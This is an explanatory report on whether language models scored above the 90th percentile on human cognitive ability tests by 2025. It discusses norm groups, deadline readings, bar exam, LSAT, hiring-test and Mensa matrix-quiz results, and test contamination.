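# Whether language models reliably exceed the 90th percentile on human cognitive ability tests by 2025

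## What the question asks

The forecasting question is whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would reliably score above the 90th percentile on human cognitive ability tests by 2025. This prediction can later be marked true or false. Cognitive ability tests include IQ tests, and scoring above the 90th percentile means doing better than nine people in ten. Psychologists built these tests to compare people with one another. Once chatbots could hold a conversation, testers began giving them the same questions.

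Any deadline that "by 2025" could mean has passed, but the answer still depends on how five parts of the question are read. "Language models" could mean the best model on the market or most models, and either the model alone or the product built around it. "Cognitive ability tests" could include or exclude university entrance exams. A percentile is a rank within a group of people, and the question doesn't specify the group. "Reliably" could require the same result on a second attempt, on a different test, or under slightly different instructions. "By 2025" could mean by the start of that year or by the end of it.

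The question compares language models with the general public on tests of abilities such as reasoning and memory, so a percentile among competitive programmers doesn't answer it. In September 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, introduced a model named o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) put o1 in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and a version with extra programming training in the 93rd. Those figures rank the models against people who enter programming contests, and programming is a skill that people study.

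Researchers who compare AI with people do not agree on the comparison group either. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would measure the percentage of adults a system outperforms, using a representative sample of those with at least an upper secondary education. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full breadth of human mental ability.) *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses "a well-educated adult" as its standard. The scale of AI levels in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reserves "Expert" for systems at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults. The 90th percentile threshold therefore has some precedent in AI research, but a system that exceeds it among all adults could still fall short among skilled adults.

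### From a raw score to a percentile

A standardised test is one that every examiner gives in the same way. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) lists the usual conditions: a quiet room, a script the examiner reads word for word, and the necessary materials. The test's developers first give it under those conditions to a norm group, a sample of people who should resemble the population the test is meant for. Everyone who takes the test afterwards is ranked against that group.

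A raw score, often just the number of right answers, means little until someone compares it with the scores of a norm group. A test taker's percentile rank is the share of that group that scored lower. In the Institute of Medicine's example, a college applicant at the 60th percentile has done better than 60 percent of the norm group.

IQ is another way of writing the same standing. The publisher sets the norm group's mean at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. (The standard deviation measures spread; on a bell curve about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) If z is the number of standard deviations by which a taker beats the mean, then

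IQ = 100 + 15 × z.

On a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 100 + 15 × 1.28 = 119.2, or about 119. Some writers round up to 120, including the Finnish clinical psychologist Eka Roivainen, who gave ChatGPT part of an IQ test in 2023 and uses that figure for the top tenth in Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*. An IQ of 115 is the 84th percentile, and 130 is roughly the 98th.

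One more correct answer can move a test taker past the 90th percentile. Suppose a test has 60 questions, and the norm group averaged 40 correct answers with a standard deviation of 8. A score of 50 gives z = 1.25, an IQ of 118.75 and a percentile rank of 89. A score of 51 gives z = 1.375, an IQ of nearly 121 and a percentile rank above 91.

Percentile scores are meant for test takers like those in the norm group. The Institute of Medicine warns that scores can be inaccurate for people whom the norm group did not include, and no norm group has included a language model. It also warns that an examiner who gives more guidance than the manual allows may overestimate the test taker's ability. A language model gets its instructions from a prompt, the text that a tester types in, and a prompt that gives too much guidance could also lead the tester to overestimate the model's ability.

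Some exams, such as driving tests, have a pass mark but no norm group, so they don't show how a test taker compares with other people. Psychologists call these tests criterion-referenced, and the Institute of Medicine includes professional licensing exams among them. Anyone who quotes a percentile on a licensing exam has to get the comparison group from another source.

### The kinds of test

In a matrix reasoning test, the taker sees a grid of abstract figures with one missing and picks the figure that completes it from several options. Raven's Progressive Matrices is the best-known example. Its standard form consists mostly of three-by-three grids with eight options each, so guessing gets about one in eight right. *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package* (Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the rules behind such grids. Some are visual, such as a shape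 turning 90 degrees from cell to cell or the number of dots growing from left to right. Others are logical. For example, if the first cell of a row holds shapes A and B and the second holds B and C, the third might hold only the shape they share (B), every shape in either cell (A, B and C), or the shapes that occur in just one of them (A and C). The taker has to work out from the rest of the grid which rule applies, and a hard item may combine several.

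Psychologists value matrix puzzles such as Raven's because they depend little on schooling. They are meant to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems, and *Development and Validation of the Open Matrices Item Bank* describes matrix tasks as strongly related to general intelligence. Besides the standard version, Raven's has an easier coloured version for young children, older adults and people with learning difficulties, and an advanced version for groups such as university students. A claim that a model scores above the 90th percentile on Raven's is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the version.

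The puzzles also have to be new to the taker. For that reason, Epifania and colleagues advise against circulating the items widely, and their software generates fresh ones. The Open Matrices Item Bank instead offers 220 items free to researchers. This helps science, but public items can end up in the text or images a model learns from. Researchers call it contamination when this training data includes test questions, answers or close copies of them. The usual precaution is to use a private test, one whose questions nobody has published.

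Test batteries measure a wider range of abilities. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS) is the most commonly used IQ test, and a psychologist gives it to one person at a time. According to Pearson's *WAIS-5 “By the numbers”* (2025), the current edition has 20 subtests and five primary index scores: verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The overall score, the Full Scale IQ, requires only seven of the subtests, which take about 45 minutes. The test is for people aged 16 to 90. Its norms are based on 2,020 people, whose scores Pearson collected in 2023 and 2024. Pearson matched this sample to the US census on five characteristics.

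A full battery is hard to give to a chatbot. Roivainen could give ChatGPT only five of the third edition's eleven subtests in writing. He left out the digit-repetition subtest because he judged that the chatbot had no short-term memory to measure, and the five nonverbal subtests because it had no eyes or hands. Later models can read images, which affects what subtests a tester can attempt. But how much of the battery a model took still matters when interpreting its reported IQ.

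Admissions and hiring tests are quicker to give, often to groups. OPM's *Cognitive Ability Tests*, guidance from the US federal government's personnel office, lists typical items such as arithmetic, verbal analogies, reading comprehension, number series and mentally manipulating three-dimensional objects. Some of these tests give one total, which employers treat as a measure of general mental ability, and others give a separate score for each ability. College and graduate admissions tests also rank people, but against other applicants, who are younger and more academic than the general public. The 90th percentile on these tests is therefore harder to reach than the 90th percentile among all adults.

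### Ability and learned knowledge

Psychologists distinguish ability tests from achievement tests. An achievement test, such as a chemistry final or a bar exam, measures what someone has learned from a particular course of study. An ability test is meant to measure reasoning, memory, or verbal or spatial skill, regardless of what the person has studied. The question is about ability tests, so it excludes the many results from medical, legal and science exams.

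The Institute of Medicine calls the distinction "not as clear-cut as some would portray it", since both kinds of test draw on things the taker has learned. Vocabulary is the standard example. People learn words at home, among friends and in school, yet vocabulary is the best single predictor of performance on intelligence tests. Admissions tests are also near the border between the two, because they mix reasoning with school mathematics.

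The distinction between ability and learned knowledge matters more for a language model than for a person. A person's wide vocabulary is a sign of something else, perhaps years of learning quickly from limited exposure, but a model has been exposed to far more text than anyone. Roivainen started with the vocabulary subtest because he expected a program trained on so much online text to do well on it. An unpublished matrix puzzle gives the model no such advantage, so a high score on it is better evidence of the ability the tests are meant to measure.

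### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable connection strengths. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then use examples and feedback to train it to give useful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

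Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, rather than the model alone, because outsiders often can't separate the two and because people use the whole system. They concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Examiners usually restrict such aids when they test people. A model that correctly finishes a number series by writing and running a small program has used a method that the norm group did not have.

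Until 2024, most chatbots started answering immediately. A reasoning model first produces a chain of thought, which is intermediate text where it can break up the problem and try and discard ideas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then gave a strained reading of each line to justify it. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

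OpenAI trained o1 to work this way by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets positive feedback for good outputs. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, OpenAI reported that its earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. o1 reached 83 percent when its answer was the most common one from 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. The AIME is an achievement test, but o1's score on an IQ test would also depend on how many attempts count.

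### Two deadlines

Strictly, "by 2025" means before 2025 begins, so the deadline is 31 December 2024. Many people would include the year itself, as they would include Friday in "by Friday", which makes the deadline 31 December 2025.

The choice of deadline matters because OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August, between the two dates. The earlier deadline leaves less than four months to test reasoning models, since OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version that December. It also matters whether the model or the published result must exist by the deadline. If a psychologist tests a 2024 model in March 2025, the result is evidence about what existed before the first deadline, but a rule that counted only results published by then would exclude it.

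### One test, most tests or every test

The phrase "on human cognitive ability tests" does not specify how many tests. The weakest reading requires models to exceed the 90th percentile on at least one recognised test, a middle reading on most recognised tests, and the strongest on every major test.

The weakest and strongest readings of the question set very different standards. Suppose there are 20 tests and, unrealistically, that their results are independent. A model with only a 10 percent chance of exceeding the 90th percentile on each test has an 88 percent chance of doing so at least once, so it would probably satisfy the weakest reading. A much better model, with a 90 percent chance on each test, has only a 12 percent chance of doing so on all 20, so it would probably fail the strongest reading.

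People who are good at defining words tend to be good at puzzles and at remembering digits too, which is why psychologists are willing to summarize a battery of tests in one score. Models are less even, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged" because they succeed on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks. Burnell and colleagues therefore want a profile across ten mental faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and treat a score below the human median on even one of them as a significant weakness.

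The two stricter readings also require a list of tests and a rule for what counts as one test. A model could earn a Full Scale IQ of 125 on the WAIS despite a poor visual-spatial index. It would pass if the whole battery counts as one test, but fail the strictest reading if each index counts separately.

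## The 90th percentile and the people it is counted against

The same test score can have different percentiles depending on the comparison group. *Test Results and Interview Guide* (2026), a sample score report from the hiring-test company HR Avatar, places one candidate in the 77th percentile worldwide, the 71st within an example company and the 64th in the United States.

The 90th percentile moves with the group in a predictable way. Suppose a group's average is m standard deviations above the general public's, and its own standard deviation is s times the public's. On a bell curve, the group's 90th percentile is then at

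z = m + 1.28 × s

on the public's scale. For the public itself, m is 0 and s is 1, which gives the usual IQ of 119. Now take a group of university graduates and suppose they average an IQ of 115 with the usual spread. Here m is 1, so their 90th percentile is at z = 2.28, an IQ of 134, and only about one adult in 90 scores that high. If the graduates are more alike than the public, with s at 0.8, their 90th percentile is an IQ of 130, which about one adult in 46 reaches.

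People who take an online quiz choose to take it, so unlike the census-matched norm group of the WAIS, they can be very different from the public. In 2023 the website Clearer Thinking gave cognitive tests to about 3,700 people, roughly half of them paid crowdworkers and the rest volunteers who had come across the survey on social media. Astral Codex Ten's *The Mystery Of Internet Survey IQs* reports an estimated average IQ of 100 for the crowdworkers and 120 for the volunteers. These figures are rough, because the tests had no norms and the site's founder, Spencer Greenberg, estimated IQs from the participants' education. If they are close to right, a person at the public's 90th percentile would be only about average among those volunteers.

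People who seek out a quiz from Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, are volunteers too. Testers have given Mensa Norway's online quiz to many chatbots, and what their percentiles mean depends on whether the quiz ranks takers against its own visitors or an estimate of the whole population. If the visitors resembled Greenberg's social media volunteers and their scores had the usual spread, their 90th percentile would be an IQ of 139.

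### One bar exam score, four percentiles

One of the most widely repeated results from GPT-4's release in March 2023 was its score on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers that many US states share. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's score as 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile, and GPT-3.5's as 213, around the 10th. The exam tests knowledge of law, so it can't settle a question about cognitive ability, but it is useful here because a later study ranked the same score against several groups.

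OpenAI cited no source for the bar exam percentile. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for data that could support the figure. The closest match was a chart of February 2019 results from Illinois, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile. (Illinois then used its own exam, which was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam but not identical.)

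Most US law graduates first take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took the exam were repeating it. Repeat takers do worse; in Illinois in February 2023, 35 percent of them passed, compared with 62 percent of first-time takers. They pull down February scores, so the median in the Illinois charts is about 264 in February, compared with about 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 was about 34 points above the February median but only about 16 above the July median, which placed it at the 68th percentile in the July chart.

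Even in July, about 23 percent of takers nationally are repeating the exam, so Martínez made a separate estimate for first-timers. Their average total is about 287.6. He inferred the standard deviation from pass rates in New York, and his published percentiles correspond to a value of about 35 points. GPT-4's score then gives

z = (298 − 287.6) / 35 = 0.30,

which is the 62nd percentile on a bell curve.

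Martínez then removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark, to compare GPT-4 with people who qualify as lawyers. About 31 of every 100 first-timers score below 270, which leaves 69. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the original 100, including the 31 who failed, so it outscores 31 of the 69 who passed. That is the 45th percentile, although the paper's abstract gives the 48th.

The table gives GPT-4's percentile in each group, and the total score that someone would need to reach the group's 90th percentile.

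| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part | Score needed for the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th | 300 |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th | 320 |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | just over 330 |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | 340 |

The written part is half the exam, and GPT-4's score on it is less certain than its multiple-choice score. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got 75.6 percent of the questions right, almost exactly its original score. The original researchers graded the essays themselves. They were lawyers but didn't report any training as bar examiners, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official scoring guide. A small grading error would matter because so many people score near the middle. Among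 those who passed, a total score of 290 is at the 31st percentile and 300 is at the 48th.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. His objection to the February chart is hard to dismiss, since official figures show who sits the exam that month. His own percentiles are less certain, because he assumes that scores follow a bell curve and takes GPT-4's essay score as given.

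In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez favours first-time takers as the comparison group, or people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. Neither group would suit a question about the general public. Ranking GPT-4 against all adults would mainly show who had studied law. Most adults never have and would presumably fail, so GPT-4 would outscore nearly all of them, as would most law graduates.

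A model can also rank high against a professional comparison group. US plastic surgery trainees take an annual exam of professional knowledge, and its published norms rank them against one another. On the 2021 exam, *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) put GPT-4 in the 97th percentile among 1,255 trainees, with 78 percent of questions correct, and GPT-3.5 in the 3rd, with 51 percent. Surgical trainees are a highly selected group, yet GPT-4 ranked far higher among them than among newly qualified lawyers, so its percentile depends on the subject as well as on how selective the group is.

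### Admissions tests

Admissions tests are more relevant to the question because they measure reasoning as well as schooling. The SAT is for applicants to US colleges, the GRE for applicants to graduate school and the LSAT for applicants to law school. OpenAI reported the following percentiles in 2023.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and writing | 87th | 93rd |
| SAT mathematics | 70th | 89th |
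| GRE verbal | 63rd | 99th |
| GRE quantitative | 25th | 80th |
| GRE writing | 54th | 54th |
| LSAT | 40th | 88th |

GPT-4 exceeded the 90th percentile on two of the six tests. On two others, the LSAT and SAT mathematics, it came close enough that the result depends on the comparison group. Most LSAT takers have finished or nearly finished a degree, so a model at their 88th percentile would probably be above the 90th among all adults. The same probably applies to SAT mathematics. The GRE writing score is too low for a different comparison group to make much difference.

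These results also depended on whether the version of GPT-4 could process images. The version that couldn't scored at the 62nd percentile instead of the 80th on the GRE's quantitative section, and at the 83rd instead of the 88th on the LSAT. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for exam questions, scored each exam with and without the questions it found, and reported the lower score. *The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests* (Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf, 2024), a study of hiring tests, points out that OpenAI often used outdated or practice versions of the exams. Outsiders can't check whether those versions were in GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

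An admissions percentile also doesn't convert directly into an IQ. Astral Codex Ten cites a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.85 between SAT scores and IQ. Because the correlation is imperfect, people who do very well on one test tend to do somewhat less well on the other. GPT-4's SAT reading score was at the 93rd percentile, or z = 1.48. Multiplying by 0.82 gives an expected z of 1.21 for a person with that score. If SAT takers were typical of the public, that would be an IQ of about 118, just short of the 90th percentile at 119. Allowing for SAT takers being above average would raise the estimate. The correlation comes from people, so it may not apply to a language model.

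The choice of comparison group matters much less for later models on the LSAT. OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, answered almost all of the questions correctly. Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI Unhobbles o1, Epitomizing the Relentless Pace of AI Progress* (2024) estimated from past LSAT results that this was the 98th or 99th percentile. That is an outside estimate, but it puts o1 well above the 90th percentile of law school applicants before the earlier of the two deadlines.

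By the end of 2025, several models were close to a perfect score on the LSAT. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models the April 2025 LSAT, which was newer than any of their training data. The test has 50 questions on logical reasoning and 27 on reading comprehension. GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 each got 76 of the 77 right when asked simply for the answer. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got all 77. A perfect LSAT score is 180, and the median for students admitted to Harvard Law School is 174.

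Ku asked the models each question separately, even when several referred to the same passage, which isn't how people take the test. But the models' margin is large, and wording made little difference to the strongest ones. The two smallest models in the study did far worse, getting 53 and 56 percent of the questions right. Both had about a hundredth as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1 and had been trained to imitate its reasoning. So even on this test, the answer for 2025 depends on whether "language models" means the best ones or all of them.

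### Hiring tests

Ability tests for hiring fit the question better than any licensing exam, and their publishers keep large records of applicants' scores. In late 2023, Hickman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 two commercial tests that employers use, one verbal and one quantitative.

Each of the 24 verbal questions presents a passage and a statement, and the test taker decides whether the statement is true, false or impossible to judge. In the practice example, every employee is a team member, a team leader or a department manager. Each team member has a mentor, and each manager has someone to mentor. The statement is that every employee is a mentor, is being mentored, or both. The right answer is "cannot say", because the passage doesn't include whether team leaders mentor anyone or have mentors.

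The quantitative test has 20 number series, each missing one number, which can be anywhere in the series. One example from the study is 3, 4, 8, 10, 13 and a blank. It alternates between two series, 3, 8, 13 and 4, 10, 16, so the answer is 16. On the real test, the taker has to type in the number rather than choose from options.

GPT-4 averaged 19.5 out of 24 on the verbal test, around the 95th percentile, and 6.25 out of 20 on the quantitative test, around the 12th. GPT-3.5 was at the 45th percentile on the verbal test and the 5th on the quantitative test. Across six ways of writing the prompt, GPT-4's verbal percentile ranged from the 91st, with only the question, to above the 99th, with a worked example. Its quantitative percentile never exceeded the 19th. Turning the number series into multiple-choice questions and moving the missing number to the end raised the two models' average from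 the 8th percentile to the 29th, still far below the 90th.

The verbal norms come from 38,896 job applicants averaging about 23 years old, nearly all applying for jobs for new or soon-to-be graduates. The quantitative norms come from 9,253 applicants for similar jobs in the United Kingdom, almost all in information technology and other professional services. Both groups are probably stronger than the general public, so GPT-4's percentiles would be higher among the public. Suppose again that such applicants average an IQ of 115 with the usual spread. GPT-4's 12th percentile on number series then corresponds to an IQ of 97, roughly the 43rd percentile of the public. Even with this generous conversion, GPT-4 is far below the 90th percentile on number series, while its verbal score exceeds the 90th percentile among both applicants and the public.

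Models introduced in late 2024 did much better on quantitative tests. In a follow-up, Hickman gave o1 commercial tests for entry-level professional jobs, where most applicants are recent graduates. In Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025), he describes the improvement over GPT-4 as impressive and concludes that few, if any, unsupervised tests will be safe from applicants who cheat with a chatbot. The announcement is good evidence that later models overcame GPT-4's weakness with numbers, but it doesn't give o1's percentiles, so it is weaker evidence that o1 exceeded the 90th percentile on every hiring test.

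Cheating could also change the norms. In an industry survey mentioned by Virginia Tech, nearly a third of applicants appeared to be using language models on unsupervised hiring tests. If a publisher collected new norms from applicants like these, a language model would have written some of the "human" answers. The score needed for the 90th percentile would rise, and a new model could fall below it with answers that would have been good enough under the old norms.

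### When the test runs out of questions

When someone answers nearly every question correctly, a test has no harder questions left to measure their ability. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. People who tie at the top don't outscore one another, so the highest possible percentile rank is 100 minus the percentage who get the top score.

On some tests, too many people get the top score for it to show whether a model exceeded the 90th percentile. Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, are graded from 1 to 5. GPT-4 got a 5 in biology, but 15 percent of students do too, so OpenAI could place it only somewhere between the 85th and 100th percentiles. GPT-4 also got a 5 in environmental science, where that grade is rarer and corresponds to at least the 91st percentile, so this result does show that it exceeded the 90th.

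The Dutch school-leaving exam in advanced mathematics has a much higher ceiling. Only 24 of 16,414 students got full marks on one recent exam, so a perfect score is above the 99.8th percentile. In *System 2 Thinking in OpenAI's o1-Preview Model*, de Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2024) gave that exam, without its figures, to the preview version of o1, released in 2024. The model took it twice and scored 76 and 74 out of 76, while the students averaged about 41. Because the exam had been online before the model's training data ended, the researchers also tried a newer exam, on which the model reached the 97.8th percentile. School mathematics is taught, so this result belongs with achievement tests.

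The results from Ku show that a perfect score is weak evidence of which model is best, because at this level a single wrong answer can change the ranking. Kimi K2 Thinking got all 77 questions right when asked simply for the answer. It missed one with a detailed prompt and three when told to reply with only a letter. DeepSeek-R1 missed one with the simple prompt and none with the other two. Ku also gave the models 1,037 questions from ten older LSATs. Kimi K2 Thinking got 97.2 percent of these right, behind GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which had tied with or trailed it on the shorter test.

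A test with a ceiling can still show whether a model exceeds the 90th percentile, as long as the ceiling is well above that cut-off. The verbal hiring test's ceiling is high enough, since 18 correct answers out of 24 reach the 91st percentile and 22 reach the 99th. But a ceiling hides how far above the cut-off a model is, because two models with perfect scores could differ greatly on harder questions. This margin matters because measurement error alone can push a model that is barely above the cut-off below it on the next attempt.

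### Skilled adults

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* adopted a scale from Google DeepMind, where Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Position* as "Levels of AGI". A system at the lowest AI level, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at least the 90th, and the next level, now called "Exceptional", at least the 99th.

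Above the Emerging level, the scale counts only people who have the skill in question. A system's English writing, for example, would compete with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. How much stricter this is depends on how many people have the skill. Suppose a fraction f of adults have it, and all of them outperform everyone who doesn't. Only the best tenth of the skilled group is above its 90th percentile, so among all adults that point is the

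100 − 10 × f

percentile. If half of adults have the skill, a system has to reach the 95th percentile of all adults to count as Expert. If one in ten has it, the system has to reach the 99th, and if one in a hundred has it, the 99.9th. On the IQ scale, those ranks correspond to 125, 135 and 146.

Programming contests suggest how much the comparison group matters. The version of o1 with extra programming training ranked in the 93rd percentile on Codeforces, an open website, but in the 49th on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the world's best high-school programmers. OpenAI gave it the contestants' ten hours to solve the six problems, with 50 submissions for each. The two contests have different problems, so the comparison is less exact than the one for the bar exam, but the Olympiad's contestants are a far more selective group than Codeforces users.

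The "skilled adults" rule may change less for cognitive ability tests than it first appears to. Nearly every adult has the skills that a matrix puzzle requires, so the skilled group is almost the whole adult population (f is close to 1), and the Expert threshold is close to an ordinary 90th percentile. The rule has more effect on a verbal test in English, where it excludes people who don't speak the language well, and it has a very large effect in law or programming.

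The scale also requires a system to reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, to count as an Expert general AI, so a 90th-percentile score on a single exam is not enough. In September 2023, six months after OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots as Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, and only Emerging at most others.

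Burnell and colleagues, who include several of the same Google DeepMind researchers, chose the broader group of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They did so because real-world situations call for abilities that people usually develop fully only in adulthood, often through formal education. Excluding less educated adults would barely move the cut-off. In a country where nine in ten adults have finished upper secondary school, the group's 90th percentile is at most the 91st percentile of all adults, an IQ of about 120. The researchers would also give people the same tasks, instructions and access to tools as the AI, rather than rely on norms that a publisher collected under other conditions.

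## Scores on matrix reasoning tests

Many of the IQ scores that news sites report for chatbots come from Tracking AI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott. Lott began giving language models a matrix reasoning test in early 2024, and the site was still adding new models in July 2026, so its scores span both of the question's deadlines.

### How Tracking AI gives the test

The public test is a free online quiz. According to Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, it has 35 puzzles that get harder as they go and a time limit of 25 minutes, or about 43 seconds per puzzle. A typical puzzle has six options. Each right answer earns one point, and there is no penalty for wrong answers. The quiz converts the points into an IQ between 85 and 145, with 100 as the population average. Mensa Norway therefore intends the scale to represent the general public and not just visitors to its site, although its page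 doesn't describe a norm group.

Lott first showed the models the original pictures, and every model failed. GPT-4 sometimes applied the right logic to a picture it had misread, which suggested that poor vision was part of the problem. To find out how much of the failure came from vision rather than reasoning, Lott described all 35 puzzles in words, aiming to be so exact that a smart blind person could draw them. A picture question rewritten as text is called a verbalised item. GPT-4 took the verbalised quiz twice and averaged 13 right answers out of 35, which gave it an IQ of 85, the lowest score that Mensa Norway awards.

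Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026) describes the procedure that Tracking AI used by April 2026. Text models get the items in words, and models that can process images get the original pictures. If a model refuses to answer, Tracking AI may repeat the question up to ten times, and the latest answer counts. Tracking AI tests many models both ways, so they have two scores, one labelled "Vision".

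The published IQ is an average over recent sittings, or complete administrations of the test. For OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the average covered seven sittings, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. A model's listed score changes as new sittings replace old ones in the average. o3's score was 136 that April, 135 in early June in Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025), and 133 a week later in Mr Branding's *From OpenAI's o3 to Grok-3 Vision* (2025).

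Repeating a question after a model refuses to answer it probably makes little difference to the score. Mensa Norway tells people to guess when they are unsure, and a blind guess earns a sixth of a point on average, or about half an IQ point. Repeats would matter more for a model that refused many questions it could solve.

Lott also worked out what a program would score by picking letters at random. With six options, it would get 35 / 6 = 5.83 puzzles right. Mensa Norway gives no scores below 85, so Lott extended the scale downwards at three IQ points per question, the rate he had observed near the bottom of the official range. The result is

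85 − 3 × (13 − 5.83) = 63.5.

In June 2025 Voronoi listed GPT-4o at 63 and xAI's Grok-3 Think at 60 when they worked from images. A person with an IQ of 63 would be below the first percentile but would still have solved some puzzles by reasoning, whereas the two models did no better than a program that picks letters without looking at the puzzles.

By the same arithmetic, a model needs 25 right answers out of 35 to reach the 90th percentile, an IQ of 119. Thirteen right answers give an IQ of 85 and 25 give 120, so each question in between is worth about 2.9 points. Twenty-four right answers would give about 117.

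### A puzzle in words

The puzzle below is invented but uses one of the quiz's common rules. Each box contains some of four lines: vertical, horizontal, falling diagonal (top left to bottom right) and rising diagonal (bottom left to top right). A text model would get a description like this one, followed by six options.

| | Left box | Middle box | Right box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | vertical, horizontal | horizontal, falling | vertical, falling |
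| Middle row | vertical, falling | horizontal, rising | all four lines |
| Bottom row | horizontal, falling | falling, rising | ? |

In each row, a line appears in the right box only if it appears in exactly one of the other two. The middle row also fits a more obvious rule, that the right box combines all the lines in the other two, but the top row rules this out because its first two boxes share a horizontal line that the third lacks. In the bottom row, both boxes have the falling diagonal, so it disappears, and the answer is a horizontal line with a rising diagonal. The columns confirm the rule by following it too. A good set of options would include all three lines together, to catch anyone who used the more obvious rule.

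*visual iq test*, a public dataset of Mensa puzzles with solutions, gives this rule for five of the Norwegian quiz's 35 questions. Each question is worth nearly three IQ points, so a test taker who knows to look for the rule could gain about 15 points.

Putting a puzzle into words can make it easier or harder. Someone looking at a picture of a star made of crossing lines has to see it as four separate parts before they can find the rule, while the text already lists the parts separately. But a person can see at a glance that an arrow has turned 45 degrees, while a reader has to work it out from two descriptions. The norms come from people who saw pictures, so finding out which effect is larger would require giving people the quiz in words.

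The descriptions also have to be exact, because one wrong word could make the right answer wrong. In Digital Twin Simulation's *Cognitive tests wave 1*, which contains verbalised puzzles from another project, two options describe the same right-pointing triangle, black above and white below, and differ only in whether a small square is beneath the triangle or to its left.

A model can fail a matrix puzzle even when every shape is described in words. *Llama 405b fp8 answer to Norway Mensa IQ Test #35*, an anonymous post, shows a Meta model attempting what appears to be a text version of the quiz's last puzzle. According to the dataset, each figure in that puzzle combines one piece that repeats along the grid's falling diagonals with another that repeats along its rising diagonals. Llama instead looked for a sequence along each row and compared the figures to the letters V and W. It rejected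 five of the six options, including the right one, and leaned towards the sixth, though its output stated that it hadn't found the pattern.

### Scores against the cut-off

Anthropic's Claude 3 came out in March 2024 and scored an IQ of 101, just above the human average. In September 2024, o1 became the first model in Lott's ranking to exceed the 90th percentile, though one more mistake would have left it below that mark. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that o1 got 25 of the 35 puzzles right, for an IQ of 120.

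The quiz had been online before OpenAI trained o1, so the model could have seen the answers. Lott therefore wrote new puzzles and kept them offline. What's brewing in AI's *o1 has an IQ of ≈120* (2024) reports that every model scored lower on this private test, but o1 kept its large lead. Neither article gives o1's private score. The Deep Dive puts AI's IQ between 100 and 120 based on the two tests. The upper figure is o1's public score, so its private score was probably closer to 100.

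The table gives the main scores since then. Models worked from text unless noted. A dash means the reports used for that date give no score for the test.

| Date | Model | Public quiz | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | – |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | 101 | – |
| September 2024 | o1 | 120 | lower than 120 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| September 2025 | best score on each test | about 140 | about 125 |
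| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 141 | – |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 141 | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 147 | – |
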